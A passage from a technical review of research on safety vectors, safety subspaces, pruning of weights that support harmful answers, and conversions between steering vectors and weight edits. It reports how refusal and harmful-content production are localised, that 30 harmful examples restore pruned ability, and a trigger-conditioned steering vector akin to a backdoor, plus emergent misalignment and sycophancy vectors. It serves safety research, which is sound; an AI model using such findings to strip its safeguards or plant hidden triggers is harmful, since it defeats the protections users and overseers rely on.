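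| Version of the model | Own questions, LoRA | Own questions, full | Outside questions, LoRA | Outside questions, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| Random entries dropped | 31.5 | 22.0 | 17.2 | 8.7 |
| Safety vector added | 13.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Both | 12.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

At best, the method cut unsafe answers to the outside questions from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent with LoRA and from 9.2 to about 1.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. Performance on the fine-tuned tasks fell by an average of 2.4 per cent with LoRA and 0.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. The vector also reduced unsafe answers in languages that were not in its harmful training data. On a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions, it cut them from 45.5 to 24.1 per cent after full fine-tuning, still above the original model's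 10.2 per cent.

The main experiments don't include a matched random vector, but the third row of the table comes close to one. For that row, the researchers set a random 30 per cent of the fine-tuning update to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate, which amounts to adding a random vector about 65 per cent as long as the update. This barely affected safety on average, but in the Hindi LoRA model it cut unsafe answers to the researchers' own questions from 21.2 to 9.0 per cent, close to the 6.2 per cent achieved with the safety vector. Random disturbance can evidently undo some of the damage in some models.

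The vector's main effect was probably to restore refusal. The fine-tuned models can't have learned to write dangerous instructions from maths problems and Hindi translations, so they could already do so before fine-tuning, which presumably weakened their tendency to refuse.

### Low-rank and sparse versions

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the RESTA experiment on newer models and compared RESTA with their own low-rank variant. They made their safety vectors from 500 harmful examples and fine-tuned the models with LoRA to sort news articles and online questions by subject. The table shows refusal rates on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

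| Model and task | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | With full safety vector (%) | With low-rank part (%) | Refusals after fine-tuning (%) | With full safety vector (%) | With low-rank part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 91 | 92 | 92 | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 68 | 63 | 68 | 20 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 86 | 69 | 85 | 4 | 51 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 4 | 33 | 100 |

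RESTA still worked well on Qwen. On Llama, it restored only some of the refusals and seriously reduced accuracy, so the small performance loss in the original study does not apply to every model. The new vectors came from five times as many harmful examples, which may have made them longer and a fixed λ less suitable.

The low-rank variant keeps only part of the safety vector. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

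σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Zhou and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests, with refusals as the answers, through the aligned model and recorded each layer's outputs. They decomposed the matrix of outputs and kept the r largest directions u₁ to u_r as the columns of a matrix U. In its basic form, the edit adds a multiple of UUᵀδ_safe to the weights, which is the part of the safety vector that writes to those directions.

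In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. This raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87 to 98 per cent but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0 per cent. Adding only the low-rank part of the weight change gave the same refusal rate, with an instruction-following score of 81.9 per cent. They conclude that safety occupies a low-rank subspace isolated from general ability.

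This is good evidence that an ordinary safety vector contains a lot besides safety and that much of the excess can be removed, but it is weaker evidence about what remains. Projection also shortens the vector, and the main comparisons are with other merging methods, not with a random projection of the same rank. The directions came entirely from refusals, and refusals were also the measure of success, so the results fit a "refusal subspace" equally well.

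Sparse harm vectors keep individual weights instead of directions. In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of a copy trained on harmful answers, set all but the largest entries of the difference to zero, and subtracted a multiple of the result from the base model. They also tested this stage of their larger method alone, scoring answers for empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness and the absence of judgement.

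With Llama-3, the edited model scored lower than the base model given a suitable prompt on three of five question sets, including the researchers' own (0.658 against 0.693). With Mistral, the edited model scored slightly higher on all five. A vector that made a model morally better in some broad sense would probably have raised the scores more. Removing a tendency towards harm and adding concern for the user appear to be different changes.

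### What else the vector could encode

The harmful training run used to build a safety vector changes several things at once. The model stops refusing, complies with a kind of request it used to decline, adopts the tone of the training answers and learns about their topics. The vector could be read as representing any of these changes, and the expected side effects differ for each reading.

| What the vector might mainly encode | What else adding it should do | Measurement |
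|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Make the model decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, but leave it able to write harmful answers | Refusals of borderline harmless requests; harm in answers when the model cannot refuse |
| Compliance in general | Make the model worse at following harmless instructions | Standard tests of instruction following |
| Tone | Make answers to unrelated questions more formal or cautious | Style ratings on ordinary prompts; harm ratings that count only usable content |
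| Topic | Weaken harmless answers about the training topics, and leave harm on other topics alone | Harmless questions on the same topics; harmful questions on new ones |
| Production of harmful content | Reduce usable harmful content on every topic, even when the model cannot refuse | Harm in answers when the model cannot refuse, plus a test of whether it still recognises harm |

RESTA's success on outside questions is evidence that its vector represents more than a narrow topic. The instruction-following scores suggest that at least Zhou and colleagues' low-rank part does not represent general non-compliance. Neither study separates refusal from the production of harmful content, because a refusal counts as a safe answer in both. To separate them, researchers have to prevent the model from refusing and then look at what it writes. Matched contrast runs would also help, since they hold topic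 and format fixed while the vector is made.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Some defences keep or remove the part of a fine-tuning update that lies in a supposed safety subspace. They depend on that subspace being specific to safety, which is a broader claim than that one vector works. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* tested this broader claim on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and three Qwen2.5 models with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

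There were two candidate sources for the subspace, the alignment update and the safety update. The alignment update is the released chat model's weights minus its base model's weights. The safety update is the change in the base model's weights after training on answers labelled as safe. Singular value decomposition splits each weight matrix of an update into terms σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, each of which maps inputs along v_i to changes in the output along u_i. The top k output directions form the columns of U_k.

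Next they fine-tuned the chat model twice, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. From each update ΔW they kept only the part inside the subspace, U_kU_kᵀΔW. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update should keep much of its effect there and the maths update should keep little. The two controls were k directions drawn at random from the same alignment or safety update, and the top k directions of a random matrix.

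The share of each update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to k. This share was about the same for the top directions as for both controls, and for maths training as for harmful training. So the changes from harmful training are not concentrated in the alignment directions. But changes along the top directions had larger effects than other changes of the same length.

The table shows this for a quarter of the directions in the alignment update. Each figure is the share of the full fine-tune's effect that remained after projection. The underlying scores are accuracy on school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of harmfulness on AdvBench, from 1 to 5.

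| Model | Maths, top directions (%) | Maths, random matrix (%) | Harm, top directions (%) | Harm, random matrix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 17 | 39 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike because the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to them. The two smallest models fit this description very well. In the other three, the top directions have a much clearer advantage over random ones for harm than for maths. The maths figures are imprecise, since full fine-tuning added only 7 to 11 points of accuracy in those three models and the scores are rounded to the nearest point. Still, the larger models could have a component that matters more for harmful behaviour than for maths.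 That component could be the general habit of answering questions in a chat, which alignment training also instils, rather than safety.

A second experiment tested whether removing the subspace could filter out the effect of harmful examples in a mixed dataset. The researchers fine-tuned on 20 per cent harmful examples and 80 per cent maths, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Deleting the top directions reduced maths ability more than deleting random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. This is strong evidence against using these particular subspaces as filters.

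General damage to the models doesn't explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, projection left scores on a broad knowledge test almost unchanged, and the models refused only 3 to 6 per cent of harmless prompts. Restricting the projection to a single layer of the smallest Qwen model did not separate its effect on safety from its effect on maths at any layer tested.

### Overlap scores

A subspace specific to safety might still exist outside the top directions of the alignment update. To look for one, the researchers compared the main directions of different updates with each other. For updates A and B, let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's squared length. Their overlap is

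‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B),

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions. It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger one and 0 if the two are at right angles. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k_A, k_B)/d.

If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should both act on it, since alignment training strengthens safety and harmful training weakens it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the largest overlap was never between the alignment and harmful updates. It was between the maths and harmful updates in the main comparison, and between the maths and safety updates when the safety update replaced the alignment update.

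The same pattern appeared when the researchers made a Llama 3.2 1B model safer with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. DPO cancels much of what the preferred and rejected answers have in common, so the result rules out the simplest way the choice of loss could explain the pattern, though only for one small model.

They then applied the overlap score to activations. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections through the models and compared the main directions of the resulting hidden states. The two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. Replacing the maths prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal did not change this result in the smallest Qwen model.

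### What these tests leave open

The overlap score does not depend on the sign of a change or on the inputs that trigger it. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Change A makes the first output rise with the first input, change B makes it fall with the first input, and change C makes it rise with the second input. All three affect only the first output, so every pair has an overlap of 1. As vectors, however, A and B have a cosine similarity of −1, and A and C have a cosine similarity of 0. If the first input signals a harmful request and the second signals an arithmetic problem, then A and B are opposite changes to safety and C is unrelated to safety.

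The researchers compare the harmful update with the negative of the alignment update, but the minus sign has no effect on the score, so a high overlap would not have shown that the two updates were opposed. The modest overlap they found also does not show that the updates are unrelated.

The training procedure may also have affected the ranking. The maths and harmful updates were both short fine-tunes of the same chat model with the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. This could explain why maths and harm overlapped most in the main comparison. It doesn't explain the result for the safety update, which the researchers made with the same settings. But that update hardly made the models safe. On the five-point scale, safety training lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released chat model scores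 1.74.

A subspace is also much larger than a vector. In a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a quarter of the output directions allows 1,024 × 4,096 independent changes, or about 4.2 million. A safety vector is one combination of them. The whole subspace can be useful for learning anything, while one combination within it affects mainly safety. Similarly, in the activation test, two groups of hidden states can vary along the same main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one.

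In the paper's conclusion, the researchers take some of this into account. They dispute the claim that a unique and stable subspace encodes safety and can be edited without affecting anything else, but they accept that individual directions may still control refusal in a given model. Their evidence against the stronger claim is good for the subspaces they tested, but less informative about a contrast vector, which they did not test.

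### Weights that harmful answers depend on

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They gave each weight W_ij the score

I(W_ij) = W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij,

where L is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W_ij). If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less likely. Strongly negative scores therefore mark the weights that support harmful answers.

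The researchers also scored weights on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and excluded the weights that mattered for them from pruning. This left about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters to prune, or some 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

To separate harmful content from refusal, they disabled the model's ability to refuse and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. They rated the results from 0 to 1 with a classifier that gives high scores only to specific, usable content. On validation prompts, pruning cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score of 0.79 by 82 per cent and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions by at most five points. It cut the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 by 95 and 91 per cent. Llama's score fell less on held-out requests, from 0.67 to 0.35.

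Several controls support the claim that these weights are special. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same matrices did almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights worked less well, especially in the Qwen models. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method to target factual knowledge, accuracy and harmfulness fell together, so the method does not isolate every ability it targets.

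The effect also generalised across topics. Editing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed examples that belonged to more than one category. Different kinds of harm shared many weights with each other but almost none with trivia questions. This resembles the earlier test, in which an edit built from some combinations of insult and setting should also work on the rest. It is the best evidence so far that some weights contribute to harmful answers in general.

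Pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, although not perfectly. When the researchers prevented refusals, the quality of Llama's explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, but the model wrongly labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent. Refusal depended on different weights. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed it, while no comparably short stretch of layers accounted for harmful answers. This fits earlier findings that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in activations.

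Pruning has side effects that standard benchmarks largely miss. Llama refused 2 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70 per cent afterwards. The Qwen models usually answered such questions, but often apologised first. When pruned models couldn't refuse harmful requests, they often produced repetitive nonsense. The weights are therefore necessary for fluent harmful answers, but they are not a complete mechanism. Orgad and colleagues note that a model with only these weights left would not work at all. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored much of the lost ability.

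"Harmfulness" may itself cover more than one concept. The researchers used the same method to find weights that contribute to emergent misalignment. Pruning those weights before fine-tuning a model on bad advice reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, though the model still learned the bad advice. Pruning the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect. So a vector that stops a model from helping with crimes may not stop it from giving bad advice unprompted.

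### How both results can hold

The subspace study and the pruning study mostly measure different things. In the pruning study, Orgad and colleagues kept the sign of each weight's effect and excluded weights that harmless tasks need. The subspace study used the largest directions of an update, with no such exclusion, and found that other kinds of learning use those directions too. If a model has a large shared component and a small one specific to harmful answers, pruning will mostly find the specific component, while the largest directions of an update will mostly reflect the shared one.

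A search through large singular directions could easily miss the specific component. Llama-3.1-8B has seven main weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so 80,000 pruned weights come to an average of about 360 per matrix, out of millions. These weights could contribute very little to the length of an update and still matter a great deal to harmful answers. Selecting the largest entries in a harm vector, as Banerjee and colleagues do, may also miss them, because the behaviour does not necessarily depend on the weights that change most in training.

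Model size also accounts for some of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues found no separation between harm and general ability in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found it only with a considerable trade-off at 7 billion. The models with clear separation had 14 and 32 billion. The subspace study used no model larger than 7 billion, so the two studies largely agree on models of similar size.

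Separation also seems to depend on alignment training. In a weaker test that left refusal in place, pruning cut harmfulness by 92 per cent in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B but by only 48 per cent in its base version, with the same limit on lost trivia accuracy. In training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented model, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and by 94 per cent after DPO, with refusal disabled and a loss of up to ten points allowed. This seems to conflict with the DPO repeat in the subspace study, but that experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and about 10,000 examples, and both may have been too small for the separation to appear.

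Pruning is also an edit in weight space. Subtracting the original model's weights from the pruned model's gives a difference vector with −W_ij at each pruned weight and zero everywhere else. So at least one vector reduces harmful content across topics and leaves most other abilities alone, but researchers constructed it by testing what each weight does rather than through training. Whether a trained safety vector such as RESTA's acts on the same weights is an open question, but fairly easy to investigate. One could set the safety vector to zero at the pruned weights, add the rest to a model that can't refuse, and measure how much usable harmful content the model still writes. One could then repeat the test, adding only the entries at the pruned weights. If neither edit reduced harmful content, although the full vector restores refusals in an ordinary model, "refusal vector" would be a more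 accurate name than "safety vector".

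## How weight changes and activation changes are related

A difference vector can affect a model's output only by changing its activations, so whether a safety vector acts on refusal, on harmful content or on something else depends on how it changes those activations. A steering vector changes activations directly. Researchers can now convert each kind of intervention into the other, at least approximately.

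### The shift that a weight edit causes

A layer with weights W and bias b turns an input x into Wx + b. The bias is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. After an edit to the weights, the output is

(W + ΔW)x + b = (Wx + b) + ΔWx.

The edit shifts the output by ΔWx, which depends on x. A steering vector v shifts the output by the same amount for every input:

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v).

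Adding a steering vector v to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias from b to b + v. Steering is therefore equivalent to a weight edit whose difference vector is zero everywhere except in that layer's biases. This holds only if the researcher adds v at every token, because no fixed bias can reproduce a vector added only at the last token of the prompt. Xu and colleagues cover changes to both the weight matrix and the bias with one formula, Δh = m₁ΔWx + m₂Δb, where Δh is the shift in the activations and m₁ and m₂ set the strengths of the two changes.

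For example, suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix changes by the rank-one matrix ΔW = ukᵀ, with u = (0, 2) and k = (1, 0). For an input x, the activation changes by ΔWx = u(k·x), so every shift lies along u, and its size depends on k·x.

| Input x | k·x | Shift from the weight edit | Shift from the steering vector (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
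| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

If (1, 0) represents a harmful request and (0, 1) an arithmetic problem, the weight edit changes the layer's output only for the harmful request, while the steering vector changes it for both. Tests that use only harmful requests could not distinguish the two interventions.

The constant vector that best approximates the effect of a weight edit, in average squared distance, is ΔWx̄, where x̄ is the mean input. For an input x, it leaves out ΔW(x − x̄). If half of the inputs are harmful requests at (1, 0) and half are arithmetic problems at (0, 1), the best constant is (0, 1). It gives harmful requests half of the intended shift and also shifts arithmetic problems, which should stay unchanged. But if the inputs are (1, 5) and (1, −5), k·x is 1 for both, so the weight edit adds the same vector in each case, as a steering vector would. How well a constant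 can replace a weight edit depends on the inputs as well as on ΔW.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) applies this idea to LoRA adapters. It calculates how the activations at a layer start to change as the adapter's scaling coefficient rises from zero, and averages the result over a sample of activations to get a steering vector.

### What each intervention can express

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison from one layer to a whole transformer block. It uses "steering" for any change to the activations, which includes both adding a constant vector and adding a change that a small added module computes from the activation itself.

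Much of a block's computation happens in its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Some of its matrices read the input and another writes the output. For small changes, shifting the MLP's input has an effect of the same form as changing the reading matrices, but it has no equivalent for a change in the writing matrix. Shifting the MLP's output can account for both kinds of change. Adila and colleagues recommend shifting activations at the end of the block instead, because the MLP accounted for only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the block's output in a small Llama model.

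The rest comes partly from the residual connection, which adds a copy of the block's input to its output. In simplified form, a block computes x + W₂F(x), where F(x) stands for the features the MLP has computed. Adila and colleagues prove that changing W₂ can reweight the features but does not change the copy of x. A linear change at the end of the block applies the same transformation to both terms of the sum. Adjusting x and F(x) independently therefore requires both kinds of change.

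Suppose x is a single number, and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The aim is to turn x + F(x) into 2x + F(x). The table shows what happens if each method gives the correct output for x = 2.

| Method | Formula | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original block | x + F(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Target | 2x + F(x) | 6 | −4 |
| Weight change | x + 2F(x) | 6 | −2 |
| Linear steering | 1.5(x + F(x)) | 6 | −3 |
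| Constant steering vector | x + F(x) + 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Weight change and linear steering | 2(x + 0.5F(x)) | 6 | −4 |

The proposition assumes that F is fixed, but fine-tuning usually changes it, and other blocks may compensate for what one block cannot do. The proposition shows that weight changes and activation changes are not interchangeable in principle, but it does not show how much this matters in a large model.

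In practice, activation changes can perform nearly as well as weight changes. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent modules that came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning on average across six reasoning and question-answering tasks, with about 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. When they trained a single constant vector per layer, the average shortfall was between 1.7 and 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model. A constant change within each layer was therefore enough for most, but not all, of the benefit of fine-tuning on these tasks.

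Adila and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter and a steering module at the same time. Without any constraint, the two learned to shift activations in much the same directions. Early in training, both updates are built from the same errors in the model's output, so they inherit the same main directions. This is a simpler explanation for the overlap than both methods finding the same concept. Forcing the two to shift activations in perpendicular directions maintained or improved accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, so the overlap was not necessary for doing the task.

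### Preference and usefulness

The unified account by Xu and colleagues also compares local weight edits, LoRA adapters and steering vectors by their effects on two matched answers to a question q: A_p, which expresses a concept, and A_n, which expresses its opposite. They assume that the probability of each answer is a product:

P(A_p|q) = P(u|q) · P(p|q).

Utility, P(u|q), is the probability that the model gives a usable answer at all. Preference, P(p|q), is the probability that a usable answer expresses the concept. P(A_p|q) and P(A_n|q) both contain utility as a factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the log-odds log[P(A_p|q)/P(A_n|q)] measure preference alone. Utility is the sum P(A_p|q) + P(A_n|q), which is also converted to log-odds.

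This separates a change in inclination from general damage, but "utility" here is narrower than general usefulness. Utility also falls if the edited model switches to an equally sensible third answer, and it doesn't measure abilities that the question doesn't test.

All three interventions showed the same trade-off. Making them stronger increased preference for the concept, but reduced utility. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations normally stay near a limited region that later layers can handle, and that strong edits push them out of it. They model the preference log-odds as

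(β + αm)D(m) + c,

where m is the strength of the edit, α measures how far it moves activations towards the concept, β and c are constants, and D(m) shrinks as the activations leave the familiar region. The formula fits most of their curves very well, with R² above 0.95. However, it has nine adjustable numbers once those inside D(m) are included, so it could probably fit many smooth curves, whether or not the explanation is right.

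There is also a simple reason to expect similar curves from all three interventions. For any one prompt, scaling a weight edit in a single layer moves that layer's output along a straight line, Wx + b + mΔWx, and scaling a steering vector also moves it along a straight line. The two differ in whether the line points the same way for different prompts, which a plot of log-odds against m doesn't show.

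Their results show that a constant vector can control these concepts as well as a weight edit can. They trained a steering vector, LoRA and a local weight edit with a loss that rewards a wide gap between the matched answers while keeping both reasonably probable. On a test that combines expression of the concept, instruction following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, Gemma-2-9B scored 1.65 with the steering vector, 1.64 with LoRA and 1.62 with the local weight edit. An untrained difference-of-means steering vector scored only 1.06, so the method of choosing the vector affected the score more than the choice between changing weights and changing activations.

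### Turning steering vectors into weight edits

A steering vector specifies which way to move a layer's output but not which inputs should trigger the movement, so converting it into a rank-one weight edit also requires choosing k.

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose k separately for each attention head and MLP neuron. Their edit has the form λv̂k̂ᵀ, where v̂ is the steering vector v and k̂ is Wᵀv, both scaled to length 1, and W is the component's output matrix. The edit therefore amplifies or weakens the component's existing output along v. The size and sign of λ depend on how closely the component's average output aligns with v, and components with little alignment receive no edit.

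This beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning, at equal performance on unrelated tasks. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length changed neurons across many layers. "Safety" again meant refusing harmful requests, this time under jailbreak attacks, so the heads edited for safety may be important for refusal in particular.

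Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build an edit that should behave like a task vector without any fine-tuning. They prompt a model to show a trait and to avoid it, and take the difference of the mean activations to get a steering direction s of length 1. Then they decompose the weight matrix into its singular values σ_i and input directions v_i, and compute

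ΔW = s ( Σ sign(μ·v_i) σ_i v_i )ᵀ,

where μ is the average input to the layer. The signs ensure that the average input moves towards the trait, and the edit has the same overall size as W itself before a coefficient scales it.

The formula guarantees a shift in the intended direction only on average. For example, let W have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let μ = (1, −1). The bracket is then (2, −1). The average input shifts by 3s, the input (1, 2) doesn't shift, and the input (−1, 1) shifts by −3s, away from the trait.

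Perin and colleagues tested the edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a language model to score three traits. They chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept the output coherent. Each cell gives the trait score, followed by accuracy on school maths problems.

| Version of the model | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 77 | 17 / 77 | 4 / 77 |
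| Steering vector | 14 / 76 | 62 / 73 | 64 / 75 |
| Sun and colleagues' edit | 27 / 75 | 89 / 76 | 81 / 74 |
| Training-free task vector | 63 / 76 | 99 / 73 | 95 / 75 |
| Ordinary task vector | 96 / 60 | 95 / 76 | 90 / 76 |
| Contrast vector | 91 / 74 | 99 / 36 | 87 / 77 |

The training-free edit controlled two of the traits about as well as vectors from fine-tuning did. It also outperformed the steering vectors, even though both came from the same kind of activation difference. To rule out differences in layer and strength, Perin and colleagues applied both methods at layer 16 and varied their coefficients. The weight edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait and general knowledge, probably because its shift varies with the input, unlike the steering vector's. Converting the vector into a weight edit therefore did not preserve its effect exactly.

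The subtraction results also cast doubt on whether the vectors' names describe what they represent. With a system prompt that encouraged the traits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.9 for evil. Subtracting the evil vector lowered this to 0.17, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.02 and cut sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. These results are easier to explain if the vectors partly control how readily the model adopts whatever character the system prompt describes than if they represent three separate traits. On a separate test of moral judgement, adding the evil vector to Llama lowered the score from 50.1 to 45.7, and subtracting it raised the score to 55.5. The vector's effect transferred to this test, but much less than the change in the trait score would suggest.

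### Turning fine-tunes into steering vectors

The reverse conversion is to start with a fine-tuned model and look for a constant shift in activations that has the same effect as the fine-tuning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried this for cases where a model infers something its training data never stated. For example, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then tested whether it could identify City 12345.

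One study trained LoRA adapters on single layers and recorded the activation shift at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of shifts had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The absolute value ignores sign, so (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the earlier table would also score 1. The result therefore shows that the adapter used a single output direction, but not that the shift was constant. Better evidence for a constant shift came from replacing the adapter with a fixed vector extracted from it. On a task about identifying unnamed functions, the fixed vector worked in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter.

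A constant shift can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared, and the model did so almost perfectly on new examples similar to the training data. The same vector was added whether or not the trigger appeared. Later attention layers probably combined it with information about the trigger, since restoring their original queries removed the behaviour.

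Reinforcement learning seems especially easy to imitate in this way. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four language models on maths problems, updating either all the weights or only one vector per layer. Accuracy with the vectors ranged from 6.9 points below full fine-tuning to 7.9 points above it. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the ability, but this relies on their assumption that a constant vector can only amplify existing features. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since answers counted as correct only in a particular format and two of the models started at about 1 per cent on primary-school problems.

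In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted constant vectors to a frozen base image generator so that its predictions matched those of a version trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors differed between blocks and stages of generation but were the same for every prompt. They recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the improvement in six image models, whereas averaging the activation differences recovered only 12 to 79 per cent. When supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to draw an unfamiliar person, constant vectors recovered only 68 to 83 per cent of the gain, and a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered more.

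Meral and colleagues also explain how one shift can improve different images in different ways. Suppose that the vector moves the keys of all text tokens by δ, where a key is what attention compares with an image token's query q. If the image token originally gives a share s of its attention to text, the new share s′ satisfies

s′/(1 − s′) = [ s/(1 − s) ] · exp(q·δ/√d),

where d is the size of the query. Starting from a share of 20 per cent, an image token for which the exponential is 2 will raise its share to 33 per cent. A token whose query is at right angles to δ will stay at 20 per cent. The shift is constant, but its effect depends on the query.

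Averages taken from fine-tuned models can also be confounded. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base contain information about the training domain, even on unrelated text. Part of the constant shift may therefore represent the topic of the training data instead of the behaviour.

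Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that such an average can also lose part of what the fine-tune does. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged the resulting activation differences over coding prompts, and added the average to each original model. The steered models gave harmful answers to unrelated requests more often than the fine-tuned models, but those answers contained much less irrelevant code. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code caused no comparable misalignment, so the misalignment didn't come from coding data alone.

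In Qwen3.5-27B, the model used for the main experiments, adding the average vector at its natural size produced harmful answers only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The researchers steered just a few layers, which may explain some of the shortfall. The steered model exceeded the fine-tuned model's rate only when they scaled up the vector. Even when its misalignment matched or exceeded the fine-tuned model's, the two models still differed.

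### Equal effects from different directions

Two interventions can produce the same output while moving activations in different directions. For example, if the rest of a model uses only the sum of two activations, adding (2, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 2), although the two vectors are at right angles. More generally, if later layers act on small shifts roughly like a matrix C, then the shifts v and v′ have the same effect whenever C(v − v′) = 0.

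In trained models, too, vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. For the unnamed functions, Wang and colleagues compared each trained vector with a more obvious one, the average activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. Both could make the model identify the function, yet their cosine similarity was very low. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to each other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained at many different layers improve reasoning by similar amounts, but that when the shift from an early vector reaches later layers, it is nearly at right angles to the vectors trained there. In Meral and colleagues' model for rendering text, using only the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average difference kept 96 per cent of the improvement.

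When a weight edit and a steering vector both reduce harmful answers, this supports the claim that each can control that behaviour, but doesn't show that they act on the same feature. They might still act on the same feature even if the activation shifts they cause have low cosine similarity, because those shifts may have similar effects on later layers.

Exchanging internal states between models can test whether a weight change and steering vectors supply the same information, which comparing their behaviour or cosine similarity cannot. Meral and colleagues took the image generator that reinforcement learning had trained to render text, and replaced the information that its image tokens read from text tokens. The generator kept 26 per cent of its improvement when the replacement came from the base model, 95 per cent when it came from the base model with the text-rendering vectors added,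 and 44 per cent when the added vectors had been fitted to a different reward. For this skill, the weight change and the steering vectors therefore supply largely interchangeable information at the same point in the model.

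## Whether probes and weight edits find the same concept

Even within a single layer's activations, a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be bad for changing behaviour, and vice versa. Training a probe for the concept a weight edit is named after, and seeing whether the edit changes the probe's readings, is therefore a natural check that may not show how the edit affects behaviour.

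### Detecting and changing within activations

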